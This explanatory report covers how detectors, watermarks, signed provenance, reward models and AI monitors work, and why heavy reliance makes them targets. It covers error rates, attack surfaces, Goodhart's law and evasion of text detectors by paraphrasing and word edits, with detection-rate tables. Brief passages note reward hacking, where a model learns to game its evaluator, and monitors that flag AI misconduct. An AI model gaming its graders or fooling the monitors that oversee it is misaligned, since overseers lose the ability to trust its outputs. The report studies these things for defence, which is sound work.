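# How trusted verification tools become targets for deception

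## What verification tools do and how their errors are measured

A verifier is any tool or procedure whose verdict others use instead of checking for themselves. For example, a university runs essays through a program that estimates whether a chatbot wrote them. A newsroom looks for a signed record of where a photograph came from. A company that trains a language model has a second model score the first one's answers, because no staff could read millions of them. Reliance is how far people or systems act on a verifier's verdict without further checks.

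Institutions can rely heavily on verification tools. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) describes how NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, ran every submission to one of its 2026 tracks through a commercial detector and rejected 178 of them (18.4%) without review. Such heavy reliance also gives people a reason to attack the tool, since fooling it once can mislead everyone who depends on it.

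### The main kinds of verifier

A content detector is a classifier that estimates from the content alone whether AI made or altered it. Some developers train detectors on labelled examples. Nakajima and Mizuno, for instance, trained a small language model on journal abstracts paired with AI rewrites of them. Other detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model, on the theory that AI prose is more predictable than human prose.

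A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a generator puts into its output so that a matching detector can find it. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's system for pictures, in which one neural network makes changes to the finished image that are too small to notice and another looks for them. With text, the generator favors words that fit a secret pattern, and the detector tests whether the pattern appears more often than it would by chance.

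Signed provenance is a cryptographically signed record of a file's origin and edits. The main standard, known publicly as Content Credentials, comes from an industry body called the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Each record contains assertions (statements such as "created" or "edited"), a claim that connects them to a signer, and a digital signature over the whole (C2PA, 2025). One required assertion ties the record to the file, typically through a hash, which is a short string computed from the file's contents. If anyone changes the contents, the hash no longer matches. Verification software recomputes the hash, checks the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers.

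The other kinds of verifier assess quality or conduct, and AI developers are their main users. A reward model learns to predict human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. Developers then use that score to train another model, which gradually learns to produce whatever scores well.

An AI judge is a language model that grades the output of other models. It usually receives written criteria and either scores an answer or chooses between two. Some developers train a model specifically for this job.

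A monitor checks an AI system's actions or written reasoning and flags misconduct. The monitor, often a language model itself, reads a log of what the system did and assigns a suspicion score. If the score is above a set threshold, the software blocks the action or refers it to a person.

### False positives, false negatives and thresholds

Checking a signature gives a yes or a no. Most other verifiers produce a number, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the number becomes a flag. (Reward models are an exception, since training normally uses the score directly.) A false positive is a genuine item that the detector flags, and a false negative is a fake that it lets through. *AEyeDE* (2026), a paper on a new text detector, gives the standard formulas:

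- False positive rate = genuine items flagged / all genuine items
- True positive rate, or detection rate = fakes flagged / all fakes

Lowering the threshold raises both the detection rate and the false positive rate. A detection rate alone is not enough to judge a detector, since a program that flags every essay catches every AI essay. Researchers therefore fix the false positive rate first, often at 1% for text, and then report the share of fakes the detector catches. Gowal and colleagues use a stricter 0.1% for image watermarks. Researchers keep this rate low because false positives can lead to false accusations, which *AEyeDE* calls unacceptable in academic and forensic settings.

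In *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026), for example, researchers set the threshold by splitting a collection of human-written documents in half. They use one half to find the score that only 1% of documents exceed, then measure the false positive rate on the other half. Another common measure is the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake above a randomly chosen genuine item (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). It covers all possible thresholds, including many that nobody would use, so a detector can have a good AUROC and still miss many fakes at a 1% false positive rate.

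Could a clever enough detector get rid of both errors? Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, sets out a standard result from statistics that says it could not, as long as human and machine writing overlap. Imagine that half of all texts come from AI, and that the detector knows exactly how likely each source is to produce any given text. Its smallest possible average error is

(1 − TV) / 2

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two sources produce every text with equal probability to 1 when no text could come from both. At TV = 0.9, for example, even this ideal detector gets 5% of texts wrong. Better software can approach the limit but cannot pass it. What can help is different evidence. A longer text may separate the sources further, a watermark changes what the machine writes, and a signed record gives the verifier something to examine besides the words.

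A detector's error rate depends on the text it checks. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) took thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate on passages of 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) and applied them to passages of 10 tokens. The false positive rate rose to 29% for one detector, Binoculars, and fell to 1% for another. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) set its thresholds for a 1% false positive rate on benchmark text and found higher rates on real web pages. The false positives clustered on particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. The web rates are probably somewhat too high, because any AI text flagged among the control pages counted as a false positive.

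A detector's false positive rate also depends on what counts as "AI-generated". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on essays applicants submitted before ChatGPT existed. Both rarely labeled these essays "AI". But when the researchers also counted GPTZero's "mixed" label as AI use and accepted less confident verdicts, its false positive rate rose about tenfold. *'Your AI Text is not Mine'* (2026) likewise found high false positive rates under some definitions of AI text, even for Pangram, whose makers trained it to keep them low.

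The very low false-positive rates vendors can cite are real, but they apply to a particular label on a particular kind of text. Detectors with such low rates also tend to miss more fakes. Nakajima and Mizuno ran Pangram on 5,000 human-written abstracts from before ChatGPT, and it flagged one. On AI rewrites of such abstracts, the share it labeled fully human ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer, a Meta model.

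Using more detectors still involves a trade-off between missed rewrites and false positives. Nakajima and Mizuno also trained a separate detector for each of 23 AI models and set each detector to a 1% false positive rate. Flagging an abstract if any detector flagged it caught nearly all the rewrites, but it also flagged 11.9% of the human abstracts, because the detectors wrongly flagged partly different abstracts. A single detector trained on rewrites from all 23 models had a false positive rate of 0.8% but missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

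### Why a 1% error rate can mean 17% of the accused are innocent

The false positive rate is the share of honest students' essays that a detector wrongly flags. Someone looking at a flagged essay needs a different number, the probability that the flag is right. That probability depends on the base rate, which is the share of all the essays checked that were written by AI.

Take 10,000 essays, 500 of them by AI, and a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate.

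| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by AI | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Written by a person | 95 | 9,405 | 9,500 |
| Total | 545 | 9,455 | 10,000 |

Of the 545 flagged essays, 95 are honest, or about 17%. The detector wrongly flags only 1% of honest essays, but these make up a large share of the flags because honest essays outnumber AI-written ones nineteen to one. Unflagged results are much more reliable here, since only about 0.5% of the unflagged essays came from AI.

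Small changes in the inputs move the result a long way. Schnell works an example with a weaker detector (95% detection, 5% false positives) and only 1% AI essays, and there just 16% of the flags are right. If half the essays come from AI, the same detector's flags are right 95% of the time. In the other direction, if Pangram's rate of one in 5,000 carried over from journal abstracts to the 9,500 honest essays in the table, it would wrongly flag about two of them. (One error is not much to estimate from, though. The upper end of Nakajima and Mizuno's confidence interval would make it about ten.)

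The arithmetic also holds only if nobody tries to evade the detector. Suppose the students who use AI learn to disguise it, and detection drops from 90% to 10%. The detector now flags 50 AI essays and the same 95 honest ones, so nearly two thirds of the flagged students are innocent. Evasion by some students therefore makes a flag weaker evidence against any student.

The problem is worse for monitors of AI systems, because serious misconduct should be rare. If one action in 10,000 is bad, a monitor with the same 90% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate raises about 110 false alarms for every bad action it catches.

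The percentage that a detector displays is different from all of these shares. Schnell points out that "98% AI-generated" might be a rescaled model score, a ranking against some reference collection, or an estimate of how many sentences look machine-made. A teacher would have to know the vendor's assumed base rate, and whether that rate fits the class, to read the percentage as the chance that AI wrote the essay.

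### What an attacker can reach

Benchmark error rates measure accidental errors, but an attacker causes errors deliberately and can target more than the detector's decision. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), catalogues attacks on watermarks, signed provenance and related tools. NIST, the US standards institute, catalogues attacks on machine-learning systems (2025). Together, the two publications cover attacks on six parts of a verification system.

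| Part | What an attacker may do there |
|---|---|
| The content | Change an item so that its score changes, remove its watermark or signed record, or add a false one |
| The training data | Insert or alter examples from which the verifier learns |
| The keys | Steal or misuse a signing key, so that a false record carries a valid signature |
| The software | Tamper with the program that marks, signs or checks files, or with the database behind it |
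| The display | Put a copied "Content Credentials" icon on a picture that has no such record |
| The person who acts on the result | Get an accurate result that people will misread |

The last row is the least obvious because every technical part can work as intended. In one scenario from Young and colleagues, someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial edit to a real photograph. The tool correctly records that AI modified the image. A website then shows only an "AI" label, and viewers dismiss a real event as fake. Young and colleagues call this a reversal attack, which makes real material look synthetic or synthetic material look real.

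The difficulty of an attack depends on the attacker's knowledge of the verifier and access to it. An attacker with no access has to guess, perhaps by practising on a similar tool. One with query access can submit items, see the verdicts or scores, and adjust the items before trying again. Scores are more useful than verdicts because they show whether a change brought the item closer to the threshold. An attacker who knows the design can work out its weaknesses directly. NIST calls an attack "white-box" when the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and "black-box" when the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works, whether or not they can query it. "Gray-box" covers the range between. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to learn how a system holds up against the strongest adversary. NIST considers black-box attacks the most practical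 because they need only the interface available to ordinary users.

The company that runs a detector partly decides who can query it and how often. Google opened its SynthID Detector website to the public on October 7, 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account can use it, and that it detects marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao. This access is useful to journalists, but forgers have it too. Google's Gemini app, which also checks for SynthID marks, limits each user to about ten images a day.

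### Three claims that people run together

People often ask a verifier whether a picture is "real". That can mean at least three separate questions: whether the file has changed since it was signed, whether someone used AI on it, and whether what it shows is true.

With signed provenance, a matching hash and a valid signature show that nobody has altered the file since it was signed, but the signer's statements may still be false. C2PA writes in its guide that Content Credentials do not indicate whether the provenance data is true. Young and colleagues add that the risk of false statements is greatest when a file is signed on an ordinary personal computer, whose owner can alter the software that writes the record.

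Any of the three media tools can provide evidence on the second claim, about AI use. A content detector estimates whether AI was used. A watermark gives a statistical match with a particular family of generators. A signed record can include the signer's statement about AI use, which is only as trustworthy as the signer.

The absence of such evidence shows much less, and even the companies that build these tools can overstate what it shows. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a help page for Gemini, correctly says that a picture without a SynthID mark may still come from another company's AI. But it also says that a missing mark means Google's AI did not make or edit the picture. That claim is too strong, because the page also says that the mark may become undetectable after many alterations.

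None of the three tools tests whether what a file shows is true. A photographer can stage a scene and sign the picture without using AI. Someone can post an authentic photograph of an old flood as news of a current one. A picture sharpened with AI may still show exactly what happened.

Checking text involves a further inference, from the document to a person. Schnell describes the steps behind an accusation of cheating: the essay resembles machine writing, so AI produced it, so this student used AI, so this student broke the rules. Each step needs its own evidence. For instance, a student may have used a grammar tool, and a detector's score cannot show whether the course allows it. At best, the score supports the first step or two.

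## Why relying on a verifier gives people a reason to attack it

If a university acts on a detector's score anyway, the score can decide whether a student passes. A wrong score is then worth having. The argument that reliance attracts attack starts from cases like this one and has four premises:

1. A verdict that other people act on has value to anyone who benefits from it.
2. The value of a false verdict grows with reliance, because one success fools everybody who would have acted on a true one.
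3. Attackers invest when the chance of success times the value of success is greater than the cost.
4. People who rely on a verifier drop their other checks, so nobody catches its mistakes later.

If all four claims are true, then the more people trust a verifier, the more reason attackers have to target it and the more harm each successful attack does. The evidence is strongest for the claim that false verdicts have value and weakest for the claim that people stop checking.

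### What criminals pay for a false verdict

Windows checks whether a program carries a digital signature from a known publisher. Publishers sign with certificates, which companies called certificate authorities issue after checking the publisher's identity. A criminal with a certificate can sign malware, which helps it get past Windows warnings and antivirus programs.

Kozák, Kwon and colleagues (2018), in *Issued for Abuse*, searched 28 forums and dozens of websites and found four leading sellers of code-signing certificates. An ordinary certificate cost $350 to $500 in 2017. One seller's online shop sold 41 in 104 days for a total of $16,150, and new stock often sold out within a day. A certificate doesn't improve the malware itself, so buyers were paying for a signature that other people's computers would trust.

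Sellers also charge more for certificates that are trusted more. Windows' SmartScreen filter warns users about programs from unfamiliar publishers, even if the signature is valid. One seller charged $400 for an ordinary certificate and $800 for one with a good SmartScreen reputation. "Extended validation" certificates, which require a stricter identity check and come with that reputation, cost $2,500 to $3,000. Recorded Future's *The Use of Counterfeit Code Signing Certificates Is on the Rise* lists prices from $299 for the cheapest certificate to $1,599 for extended validation with a SmartScreen reputation. CyberInsider's *Inside the Underground Market for EV Code Signing Certificates* puts the extended kind at $2,000 to $6,500.

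The more trusted certificates also cost more to supply, so reliance explains only part of these price gaps. One shop estimated that a new certificate needs 2,000 to 3,000 installs of harmless software before the warnings stop. Kozák and colleagues think the price of extended validation is probably explained by the vetting and by a hardware token that the seller has to post to the buyer. The higher figures are also only asking prices, since all 41 observed sales were of ordinary certificates. Still, a seller could not keep charging double for a reputation unless some buyers thought it was worth that much.

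### When an attack pays

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modeled attacks on a classifier as a game, with spam in mind. Early filters worked well until spammers learned to add innocent words and break up suspicious ones with punctuation. In the game, the adversary gains a fixed value from getting a message past the filter but loses some value with each change to the message. The adversary looks for the changes that would get it through with the smallest loss, and makes them only if that loss is less than the gain, so a spammer will not edit an email so heavily that it no longer sells anything.

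The game assumes that each side knows the other's costs and methods. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker starts with perfect knowledge. They found efficient ways for an attacker to learn enough about simple (linear) classifiers to attack them, and showed that these methods worked on real spam data.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) studies people who game a rule without necessarily being malicious. A player called Jury publishes a classifier. Another player, Contestant, sees it and may change their own data before Jury classifies them, but the change subtracts points from their score. Acceptance scores +1 and rejection −1, so Contestant will change their data to turn a rejection into an acceptance if doing so subtracts less than 2 points.

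The number of books in a child's home predicts success at school, but if a school used it for admissions, parents could buy books and leave them unread. The school could respond by raising its cutoff. Suppose it wants children from homes with at least 100 books, and parents would pay for up to 50 more to get a child in. A cutoff of 150 would keep out families who started with fewer than 100, but families who started with 100 would have to buy 50 more.

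Neither game treats trust as something that can change. The value of fooling the classifier is a fixed number, so the models support the cost-benefit rule without showing that more reliance brings more attacks. To see when it would, split the value into parts. An attack pays when

p × N × r × g > c

where p is the chance of success, N is the number of people who receive the verdict, r is the share who act on it without checking, g is what the attacker gains from each of them, and c is the cost.

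More trust means a higher r, but people often trust a detector more because it has become harder to fool, which lowers p. If detection improves from 60% to 95%, a fake's chance of getting through falls from 40% to 5%. N × r would then have to grow more than eightfold for a single attempt to become more attractive than before.

Once an attacker finds a method that works repeatedly, they don't have to search for another, and the probability of success, p, is close to 1. Each additional person who relies on the tool then adds to the attacker's return. So reliance should matter most for attacks that people can reuse or sell.

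A market for evasion tools has grown up around essay detectors. Oman Observer's *Student cheating impossible to detect in an AI era* describes "humanizers", which rewrite AI text, and "autotypers", which type it into a document at human speed with fake typos and revisions. An autotyper has hardly any use except to satisfy someone who checks how a document was written. Some companies sell both detectors and tools for evading them.

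Turnitin, which sells plagiarism and AI detection to schools, has repeatedly had to extend its product. According to Plagiarism Today's *Turnitin Launches Anti-AI Humanizer Feature* (2025), it released an AI detector in February 2023, a tool to detect AI paraphrasing in July 2024 and one to detect the use of humanizers in August 2025. Turnitin's explanation, in THE Journal's *New Turnitin Bypasser Detection Feature Helps Identify Use of AI Humanizer Tools* (2025), is that humanizers shift students' attention from using AI to hiding it. Turnitin has a commercial interest in this explanation, but the sequence of releases is what one would expect if relying on a detector creates demand for ways to evade it.

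### Do people stop checking?

Sometimes an institution's rules remove the human check on a verifier. At NeurIPS, for example, reviewers had no chance to catch any errors the detector made on the 178 rejected submissions.

It is harder to tell what individuals do when they rely on a verifier. The usual example is the browser padlock, which shows that the connection to a website is encrypted, not that the website is honest. Security advice still taught people to look for it. Domain Name Wire reported that the security firm PhishLabs found the encryption behind the padlock on half of the phishing sites it detected in one quarter. Google later put the figure at nearly all phishing sites, in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Chrome is ditching its browser security warning*, and said that only 11% of participants in a 2021 study understood exactly what the icon meant. In May 2023, the Chromium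 Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* announced that Chrome would retire the icon.

This shows that most people misread the padlock, but not that it made them less careful. Malwarebytes' *Chrome casts away the padlock* (2021) suggests that victims noticed a fake site's slightly wrong design and let the padlock reassure them, but that is a guess about their thinking. Nobody in these accounts measured whether people looked at the web address less often when they saw the icon. Malwarebytes also gives a simpler reason why phishing sites got padlocks, which is that certificates became cheap or free. Phishers may have used them for that reason, regardless of how much the public trusted them.

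### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law. The examples below come from that paper, except the basketball one, which is from *Embedded Agency* (2019).

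| Variant | How the measure and the goal come apart | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest scores also picks the largest lucky errors | A team drafts basketball players by height alone and misses better, shorter ones |
| Extremal | The relationship holds for ordinary values but not for extreme ones | A wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit |
| Causal | An intervention changes the score without changing what it stood for | A teacher raises test grades, and nobody has learned more |
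| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | British officials in India supposedly paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras |

Only the adversarial variant involves an attacker. A verifier can therefore become less reliable under heavy use even if everyone is honest, because people keep choosing whatever it scores highest.

In the regressional case, the score is the true quality plus random error. If both follow a bell curve with the same spread, an item that scores 4 points above the mean has a true quality only 2 points above the mean, on average. Picking a higher-scoring item still gets you a better one on average. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this can reverse if very large errors are common enough (technically, if errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality). Among the top scores, a higher score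 then goes with lower quality.

A verifier can fail under pressure, but it doesn't always. An attacker makes failure more likely by searching for the verifier's large errors instead of meeting them by chance. The same concern applies to models that developers train against a score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) set adversarial effects aside because the models of the time were too weak to produce them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes training that teaches a model to treat its evaluator as something to game.

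### Do the best detectors do the most damage?

Young and colleagues describe a paradox about content detectors. As detectors improve, people trust them more, so people are most likely to believe the fakes that the best detectors miss. The researchers call these failures potentially the most devastating.

That is plausible for each individual miss, but a better detector also misses fewer fakes. If a detector checks 200 fake images and 800 real ones, and wrongly flags 5% of the real ones, 760 real images pass.

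| Detector | Fakes that pass | Share of passed images that are fake | Share that viewers expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 60% | 80 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Catches 95% | 10 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Caught 95%, now 60% after attackers adapt | 80 | 9.5% | 1.3% |

Suppose each detector checks the same 200 fake images. The 60% detector lets 80 through, and if viewers stay wary and believe only half of those, they are fooled by 40. The 95% detector lets 10 through, so viewers who believe every image that passes are fooled by 10. If attackers change nothing, the better detector does more harm only if viewers would have believed fewer than one in eight of the fakes that the weaker one let through.

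The paradox holds in the last row. Viewers who remember the 95% detector expect about 11 fakes among the 840 images that pass, but there are 80. If they believe them all, they believe twice as many fakes as they did with the weak detector, which nobody fully trusted. Detection falls to 60% in this row, but any rate below 80% would let through more than 40 fakes, which is already worse than the starting point if viewers believe them all.

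A fall of this size is realistic. Young and colleagues speculate from their own tests that good detectors could be about 95% accurate on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They cite research in which sophisticated attacks often cut the share of deepfakes detected to below 70%, and in some cases below 30%. The comparison is rough because accuracy and detection rate are different measures. At a 30% detection rate, 140 of the 200 fakes would pass. Defenders can also adapt. When Microsoft's researchers trained a detector on images made to fool it, the success rate of black-box attacks fell from 41% to 2%. They expect this training to help against less sophisticated attackers.

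Where the contest settles is an open question. Dalvi and colleagues proved that their game has a stable outcome, in which neither side gains by changing only its own strategy, if every possible alteration either has the same cost or is impossible. They left the general case open. In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton examined whether such a contest can reach a stable outcome.

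### Objections to the argument

Relying on a verifier may mostly redirect attacks toward it without creating new ones. The total amount of crime seems to depend on the money to be made, and little on trust in a tool. Phishers would want bank passwords just as much if browsers had never shown a padlock. The certificate trade also fits this pattern of redirection. Malware authors had reasons to infect computers long before SmartScreen, but Kozák and colleagues found that the need to get past it played a growing part in the demand for certificates.

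Verifiers may also deter deception. Young and colleagues list deterrence as a possible benefit of marking and signing media, although in their internal analysis they expected little benefit from any one method for some kinds of harm. Even a verifier that people can evade may reduce harm by making evasion harder. *Adversarial classification* (2018), a later paper with the same main title as Dalvi's, gives the example of fraudsters who learn that large transactions attract attention and switch to smaller, more frequent ones, which take more work for the same money. Hardt and colleagues likewise note that a spammer who removes a malware link to get past a filter has removed the point of the message. Their classifier, which allows for gaming, outperformed a standard one on review spam from a Brazilian social network, even when there was little gaming and they had misjudged how hard gaming was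 for the spammers.

Attackers can exploit people's reliance on digital signatures by obtaining trusted certificates, even though the signatures themselves have kept working through decades of heavy use. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, collected 3.2 million signed malicious or unwanted Windows files. About 1.3 million had invalid signatures, often copied from other software, which trigger a warning. Most of the others carried certificates from publicly trusted authorities, which do not. Where the researchers could tell how attackers got these certificates, the attackers had stolen a signing key, used a real company's identity or invented a company. The number of files signed with the more advanced methods increased fourfold from 2010–2016 to 2017–2023, and the authorities had revoked only 17.56% of the certificates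 used to sign malware.

Attackers have broken the cryptography too. The Flame malware of 2012 used a forged certificate that exploited MD5, an outdated hash function. Zhao and colleagues consider such attacks largely impractical since Microsoft dropped MD5 certificates in 2013. Their study excluded these attacks, so its data cannot show how rare they are. The cryptography has mostly held, and criminals have bypassed it by attacking the identity checks and the storage of keys. The cost-benefit rule predicts this, because heavy reliance on a verifier draws attackers to whichever part is easiest to attack.

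### Evidence that could decide between these accounts

The most useful test would change how much people rely on a verifier while keeping the reward and difficulty of attacking it the same. Universities could provide such a test, because some treat a detector's flag as a reason to talk to the student, while others might treat it as grounds for a penalty. If reliance drives attacks, students at the stricter universities should use humanizers more, even where the same grades are at stake. Humanizer use should differ little if only the reward matters. Certificate prices offer another test. If the price of a type of certificate jumped when an operating system started to rely on it, and vetting hadn't changed, the increase would be hard to explain by the cost of supply.

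Testing whether a verifier deters forgers requires counting all attempts, not just the successful ones, before and after it comes into use. The count should also cover places without the verifier, since forgers who move to an unprotected website have not been deterred.

The easiest question to study directly is whether people stop checking. Researchers could show the verifier's verdict to a random half of participants, include some fakes that the verifier missed, and record who still searches for the source or examines the web address. They could then announce that attackers have found a way past the tool and measure how long participants keep trusting it. In the worked example, that delay determines how long viewers go on believing all 80 fakes.

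## Evasion: fakes that pass content detectors

In that example, attackers reduced the detector's success rate from 95% to 60% by finding ways around it. Evasion means getting material past a verifier that should have flagged it. It matters most where nothing else can identify a fake. Young and colleagues point out that malicious media from open-source generators will not carry a watermark or a signed record, which leaves content detectors as the main defense.

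### What text detectors measure

A language model estimates how likely each possible next word is. The simplest text detectors run a document through such a model and check how likely each word was, or how highly the model ranked it. AI text tends to be more predictable than human text because generators mostly pick highly ranked words. Researchers call these detectors "zero-shot" because they need no labelled examples.

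Predictability also depends on the subject. A strange request makes a chatbot use unusual words, and a simple detector may take the answer for human writing. Binoculars corrects for this by using two closely related models. It divides how surprising the text is to one model by how surprising the other model's predictions are to that same model. An odd subject raises both numbers, so the ratio changes less. *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (Shportko and Verbitsky, 2026) reports tests in which human texts typically scored around 1.0 and the cutoff for AI was 0.901.

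DetectGPT and its faster successor, Fast-DetectGPT, measure how much less likely a text becomes when a few of its words change. The drop is usually larger for AI text, because the generator had already chosen likely words.

Trained classifiers, which usually start from a small language model such as RoBERTa, learn from labelled examples instead. They can detect habits of style and vocabulary that a predictability score misses. RADAR, a classifier used in several of the tests below, was trained against a paraphrasing program. Simple statistics also carry some information. Shportko and Verbitsky used five, including variation in sentence length, which tends to be greater in human writing.

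### Unfamiliar generators and edited material

A classifier learns from the output of the AI models available when it was built. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues note in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) that it needs new examples whenever a new model comes out. Zero-shot detectors don't need that training, but they work best with access to the model that wrote the text, which outsiders rarely have for commercial chatbots.

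*Attacking Only Half the Data* found that the choice of generator affected eight of the nine detectors it tested more than any deliberate attack did. Pangram's very uneven results on rewrites from GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer fit this pattern. *Benchmarking AI Text Detection* (Pudasaini, Miralles and colleagues, 2025) also found leading detectors quite unreliable on unfamiliar subjects and new kinds of evasion.

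Editing causes a different problem for detectors, because the edited text may resemble neither the human nor the AI examples that their developers used. A person who reworks AI sentences adds less predictable words, and a second AI model replaces the first one's wording with its own.

Most image detectors are also trained classifiers. They learn traces that generators leave in a picture, such as patterns in fine texture or noise, which vary by type of generator. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes a plugin designed to spot fake profile pictures from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older technique that is good at faces. GIJN warns that tools tuned to GANs may do worse on diffusion models, the technique behind Midjourney and Stable Diffusion.

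Cropping, resizing and compression can also remove or blur the fine traces that detectors look for. Young and colleagues add that detectors have more trouble with pictures that AI has only partly filled in or extended, where many of the pixels may still come from a camera. They also expect detection to become harder as phones apply AI improvements to ordinary photographs, because detectors will have to separate cosmetic changes from ones that alter what the picture shows.

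### A limit on every text detector

Schnell's formula gave the smallest average error that an ideal detector could make when human and AI writing overlap. Sadasivan and colleagues derived a related limit on AUROC:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

At any threshold, a detector flags some set of possible texts. Its detection rate is the chance that an AI text falls in that set, and its false positive rate is the chance that a human text does. The total variation distance (TV) is the largest gap between these two chances across all possible sets, so the detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most TV.

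AUROC is the area under a graph of the detection rate against the false positive rate. Guessing gives a diagonal line with an area of 1/2 under it. A detector can raise this line by at most TV at every point, which would add TV to the area. But the detection rate cannot exceed 100%, which cuts a triangle with an area of TV²/2 off the top.

If TV is 0.2, the limit is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. Even the best possible detector would then rank a random AI text above a random human text only 68% of the time.

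| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The last column matters more to a school because a detector with an almost perfect AUROC of 0.995 could still miss 9% of AI essays at a 1% false positive rate, and more if it is less than ideal.

The theorem doesn't show how large TV is. To argue that detection keeps getting harder, Sadasivan and colleagues must also assume that better language models bring TV down. To test this, they first used an artificial language simple enough to calculate TV exactly, and found that larger networks came closer to the original. They then compared four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019, with the web text it imitates. The true distance was impractical to estimate, so they sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups and compared sequences of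 groups. Larger models again came closer.

This is weak evidence about current chatbots. Five groups are too few to show most of the differences between two texts. GPT-2 was also trained only to imitate web pages, whereas companies now train chatbots further to give answers that people prefer, which could make their prose more or less like ordinary human writing.

Detector results provide a better check, because the detection rate minus the false positive rate cannot exceed TV. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Binoculars caught 74% of the AI texts in RAID, a collection published in 2024, at a 1% false positive rate. TV for that collection is therefore at least about 0.73, far above the 0.2 in the example. But an attacker could make it much lower. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that someone could train a model to write like one particular group of people, and the distance that matters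 would then be between the model's writing and that group's.

### Longer texts and larger samples

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, accept the formula but reject the pessimistic conclusion, mainly because a verifier often has more than one sample. Someone checking whether a bot runs a social media account, for example, can read hundreds of its posts.

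Suppose a clue appears in 60% of AI posts and 40% of human posts, and nothing else distinguishes them. The total variation distance (TV) for a single post is 0.2, and a detector that uses the clue is wrong 40% of the time. With 25 posts from one account, the detector can check whether the clue appears in most of them, and it is wrong about 15% of the time. With 101 posts, the error rate falls to about 2%.

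If the total variation distance (TV) between two sources is above zero, the TV between sets of independent samples from them approaches 1 as the sets grow. The number of samples a detector needs grows with 1/TV², where TV is the distance between the sources, so halving that distance quadruples the number. Chakraborty and colleagues also tested a simple classifier on news and Wikipedia passages. Its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it received two passages from the same source instead of one.

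*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey of the field, supports this reply and notes that the original result leaves out the number of texts and their length. But the two results are compatible, because Sadasivan's formula limits what a detector can do at a given distance, while Chakraborty's describes how that distance grows with more evidence.

The reply has limits. Its ideal detector compares the exact probability that a human would write a text with the probability that the AI would, but nobody knows the human probability. The simple version of its theorem also assumes independent samples. Sentences in an essay share a subject and an author, so each one adds less evidence, and a second version that accounts for this requires more samples. The samples must also come from the same source. A teacher could examine a student's work from a whole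 term, but that helps less if the student used AI for only one essay.

Some real detectors work better on longer texts. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Fast-DetectGPT's detection rate fell from 72% to 32% when the researchers cut texts to 50 words. Binoculars held steady in that test, but Shportko and Verbitsky found that it separated human and AI writing much better at 512 tokens than at 32, with little improvement beyond 512. Having more documents can also help, even against a determined attacker. In *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints*, Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) found that a new form of evasion beat every detector they considered on single documents, but that human and AI writing became distinguishable again as the number of documents grew.

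### Paraphrasing in 2023 and now

Paraphrasing is the standard test of evasion because it is easy and keeps the meaning. It appeared very effective in 2023, when Sadasivan and colleagues reported that repeated paraphrasing cut the AUROC of zero-shot detection from 0.965 to 0.252, which is worse than guessing.

Newer detectors are better at catching text after a single, ordinary paraphrase. *Attacking Only Half the Data*, from October 2026, gives detection rates on the RAID collection with thresholds set to give 1% false positives. The table shows five of the paper's nine detectors.

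| Detector | Type | Unaltered AI text | After one paraphrase | After word-level edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | Zero-shot | 74% | 68% | 30% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Zero-shot | 69% | 59% | 22% |
| Lastde | Zero-shot | 41% | 18% | 9% |
| RADAR | Trained | 24% | 21% | 16% |
| RoBERTa | Trained | 23% | 19% | 17% |

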